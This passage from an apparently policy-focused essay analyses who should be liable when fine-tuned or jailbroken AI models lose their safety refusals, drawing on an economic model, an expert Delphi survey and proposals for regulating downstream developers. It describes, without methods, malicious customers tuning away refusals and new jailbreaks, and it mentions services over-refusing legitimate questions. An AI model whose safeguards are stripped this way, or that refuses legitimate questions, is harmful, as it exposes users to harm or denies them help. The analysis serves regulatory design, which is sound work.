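| 0.60 for B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for P | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for P and 1.00 for B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict minimum for B alone raises safety, but B loses its whole profit. Minimum levels for both companies double safety and leave both better off than they would be with no rule. The companies could not achieve this with an informal promise, because once P had raised safety to 0.50, B would earn most by adding only 0.25. The rule lets P rely on B to meet its minimum.

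Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate their shares after the regulator announces the rule. In their example with a minimum of 0.49 for B, P's share rises to about 88% and B's profit falls to zero, but final safety is again 0.49. They prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some minimum imposed on the specialist alone lowers safety. They also solve 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again find that minimums set just below the unregulated safety level could lower safety.

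The result assumes that P knows the rule before it invests and is confident that B will comply. It also assumes that B can make up for whatever P leaves out. B can add filters, but it is doubtful that B can make up for missing safety training. Finally, the result assumes that customers will pay more for a safer product. If they can't tell how safe it is, P and B may invest very little without a rule, so a weak minimum would displace less voluntary investment.

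The least realistic assumption is that B can never make the AI model less safe. In the equations y is always at least x, but harmless fine-tuning often weakens real AI models' refusals, so the equations leave out B's most likely failure. They also reduce safety to a single number and include no attackers. I would not use them to decide how strict a rule should be, but they do give a good reason to be wary of a law that requires builders to pass an easy test and requires nothing of their suppliers.

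### What 272 experts thought

Experts asked about AI risks in general put most of the responsibility on developers and governments. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, including cyberattacks, false information and inequality. The survey was a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own.

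The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues point out that the groups expected to act therefore have less incentive to do so than the groups that would be hurt.

This gives some support to a substantial duty for P, but little guidance on how P, C and B should divide the work. The experts rated responsibility for broad risks, not for a tuned model that has lost its refusals. The study's definition of responsibility also combines who can address a risk, who should address it, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. For B's copy, these could be three different companies. C can block the copy, many people would say P should have built a more durable model, and B launched without testing.

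A Delphi study measures informed opinion, and agreement among experts doesn't prove that a rule would work. The study is also not fully independent support for Berkeley's risk-management profile or CoSAI's framework. Jessica Newman, who co-wrote the profile, and Josiah Hagen, who co-led CoSAI's work on the framework, both co-wrote the study. Many of its authors were also panellists, so Newman and Hagen may have been on the panel. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence how the researchers collected or analysed the data.

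### Proposals for regulating downstream developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* makes a more specific, three-step proposal. Governments would first publish voluntary guidance for original developers and the downstream companies that modify their models. Any law on original developers would then require them to deal with risks from modification. Governments would regulate downstream companies directly only if modified models continued to cause harm despite these measures.

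Original developers' duties could include vetting customers, monitoring tuning jobs and allowing a safety margin for changes that customers are likely to make. For example, a rule could ban tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute unless the developer carries out extra checks. This would catch tuning that greatly increases a model's abilities, but not tuning on ten harmful examples, so it would have to work alongside the other measures.

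A downstream company would have duties of its own only if it modified a model the law already covered and either significantly altered the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or had another reason to believe its changes could have created an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register with the authorities and show either that its changes had not raised the risk too far or that it had put effective protections in place.

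This would let a regulator act directly against a malicious customer without burdening thousands of harmless builders. However, the word "knowingly" could discourage careless builders from running the test they most need. If B tests its copy and finds that refusals have weakened, it may have to register, whereas if it never tests, it can say that it did not know.

The second condition reduces this problem, because a warning from the original developer could give B a reason to believe that its changes were risky. P could warn every customer that tunes a model, but a standard notice would soon mean little. It would be better for the fine-tuning service to test every copy and send B the result, so that B could no longer benefit from not knowing whether its changes were risky.

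### Three failures under the five rules

The rules differ most clearly when each is applied to the same failure. The table does this for B's harmless tuning, a malicious customer who tunes P's model to remove its refusals, and a new jailbreak that works on P's original model.

| Rule | B's harmless tuning weakens refusals | A malicious customer tunes P's model | A new jailbreak works on P's original |
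|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | P answers, even for a copy on C's service that it cannot inspect | P answers; it can vet its own customers, but not people who have downloaded the weights | P answers, and can repair the original |
| Threshold | B is far below the threshold; probably P, and mainly for systemic risks | The same, because the job is tiny | P, mainly for systemic risks |
| Product | B answers, perhaps without knowing what went wrong | The attacker, if it offers a public service; otherwise possibly nobody | Each builder has to block the jailbreak separately |
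| Tuning | The service answers, or B if it tuned downloaded weights | The service answers, and can refuse the job; with downloaded weights, only the attacker | Nobody, because no tuning caused the failure |
| Safeguard | P is accountable and B "responsible", or B is accountable as the provider of its copy | The same, with no penalty from the framework | P for the model's weakness, B for the application's guardrails |

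The tuning rule handles B's harmless tuning best, because the service can test the tuned copy before anyone uses it. But if the service carries all the risk of harmful answers and loses little from unhelpful ones, it may block too many copies or make them refuse legitimate questions about crime. B should therefore keep the duty to specify what the assistant must be able to answer, and the service should also have to measure unnecessary refusals.

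Some copies would pass through more than one company. Suppose B tunes P's open-weight model on its own machines and then uploads the result to C for more tuning. If C compares the final copy only with the one B uploaded, it will miss the damage from the first round. C would have to compare the final copy with P's original and refuse copies whose history B cannot explain.

A malicious customer is a harder case for every rule. The tuning rule works as long as the attacker needs a hosted service, but an attacker whom P turns away can try C. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* suggests refusing customers who have previously modified a model in breach of their obligations, which would need a central register. That could stop repeat attackers, but it would also need an appeals process, because a service may mistake an honest customer with bad test results for an attacker.

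Once the attacker has the weights, none of the five rules can stop the tuning. The developer rule could prevent it only beforehand, by making P keep the weights of a dangerous model private. That restriction is reasonable if the model without its refusals could help someone make a biological weapon, but much too strict if the model could at worst write a convincing scam email, since many existing models can do that too.

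A new jailbreak on P's original model shows the main gap in the tuning rule, which would leave nobody with a duty to repair that model unless P is made responsible for it. Under the product rule, thousands of builders would each have to write a filter for the same weakness, and the slowest would leave their users exposed. The safeguard rule sensibly has P repair the model and B limit what the assistant can do if the jailbreak works.

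P's repair would still not reach the copies that customers have already tuned. A version of the tuning rule could require each service to test the copies it hosts against the new jailbreak and tell the affected customers. If C runs the service, P would first have to send C the jailbreak in confidence. For downloaded weights, P could only publish a warning and a repaired version.
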